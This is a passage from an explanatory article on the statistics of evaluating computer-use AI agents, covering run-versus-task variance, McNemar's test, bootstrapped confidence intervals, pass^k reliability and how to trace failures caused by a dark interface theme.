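where $\sigma^2$ measures how much the theme's true effect differs between tasks, and each $v$ is the average run-to-run variance in that theme. Adding runs shrinks only the second part, while adding tasks shrinks both. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) likewise finds diminishing returns from extra runs, particularly when there are many tasks.

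When there is only one run per theme, researchers can use McNemar's test, which uses only the tasks whose result changed. If the theme had no effect, each of these tasks would be as likely to change from failure to success as from success to failure. Six tasks all changing from success to failure would then be surprising, because the probability of all six changing in the same direction, whichever it is, is about 3%. For five tasks, the probability is about 6%, just above the usual 5% threshold.

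By this standard, an agent in Gong and colleagues' 20-task comparison would have to lose at least six tasks, or 30 percentage points, for the result to be statistically significant. The agent that combined GPT-5.1 with UI-Venus fell from eight completed tasks to six in the dark theme, a drop that chance could easily explain. If 15% of results changed between themes, researchers would need about 470 paired tasks to have an 80% chance of detecting a real drop of five percentage points.

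Confidence intervals should reflect the choice of tasks as well as the variation between runs. A common method, the bootstrap, draws many random samples of tasks from the test, allowing repeats, and recalculates the score for each sample. For GPT-5.4 mini's 85.4% pass rate in *ComponentBench*, this gave an interval from 81.5% to 89.0%, much wider than the difference of about one point between runs. All runs of a task have to stay together in each sample, because treating twenty tasks run five times each as 100 independent tests makes the interval too narrow.

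Repeated runs can also show whether a theme causes misses that retrying can't fix. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (2026) uses pass^k, the chance that an agent completes a task in all $k$ attempts, averaged over tasks. Suppose an agent's average success rate is 80%. If every attempt at every task has an independent 80% chance of success, pass^3 is about 51%. If four tasks in five always succeed and the fifth always fails, pass^3 is 80%. An unreadable icon should produce the second pattern, with the same tasks failing every time.

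Gong and colleagues applied a similarly strict rule to five versions of each task: the original, a Chinese translation, a rewording, the dark theme and tablet format. Six of the nine agents never completed all five versions of a task, and the best, Gemini 3 Pro with UI-Venus, did so for 15% of tasks. They interpret this as extreme brittleness, but chance could explain part of it. An agent with an independent 70% chance of completing each version would complete all five 17% of the time.

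If an agent completes a task in every light run and fails it in every dark one, researchers can look for the step where the runs diverge. They could then turn that step into a single grounding question, asking the model to locate the target in the dark screenshot and then in the light version of the same screen. If the model misses the target only in the dark version, the task probably failed because the agent misread the screen. If it finds the target both times, something else caused the failure, perhaps the agent's planning or its memory of earlier steps.
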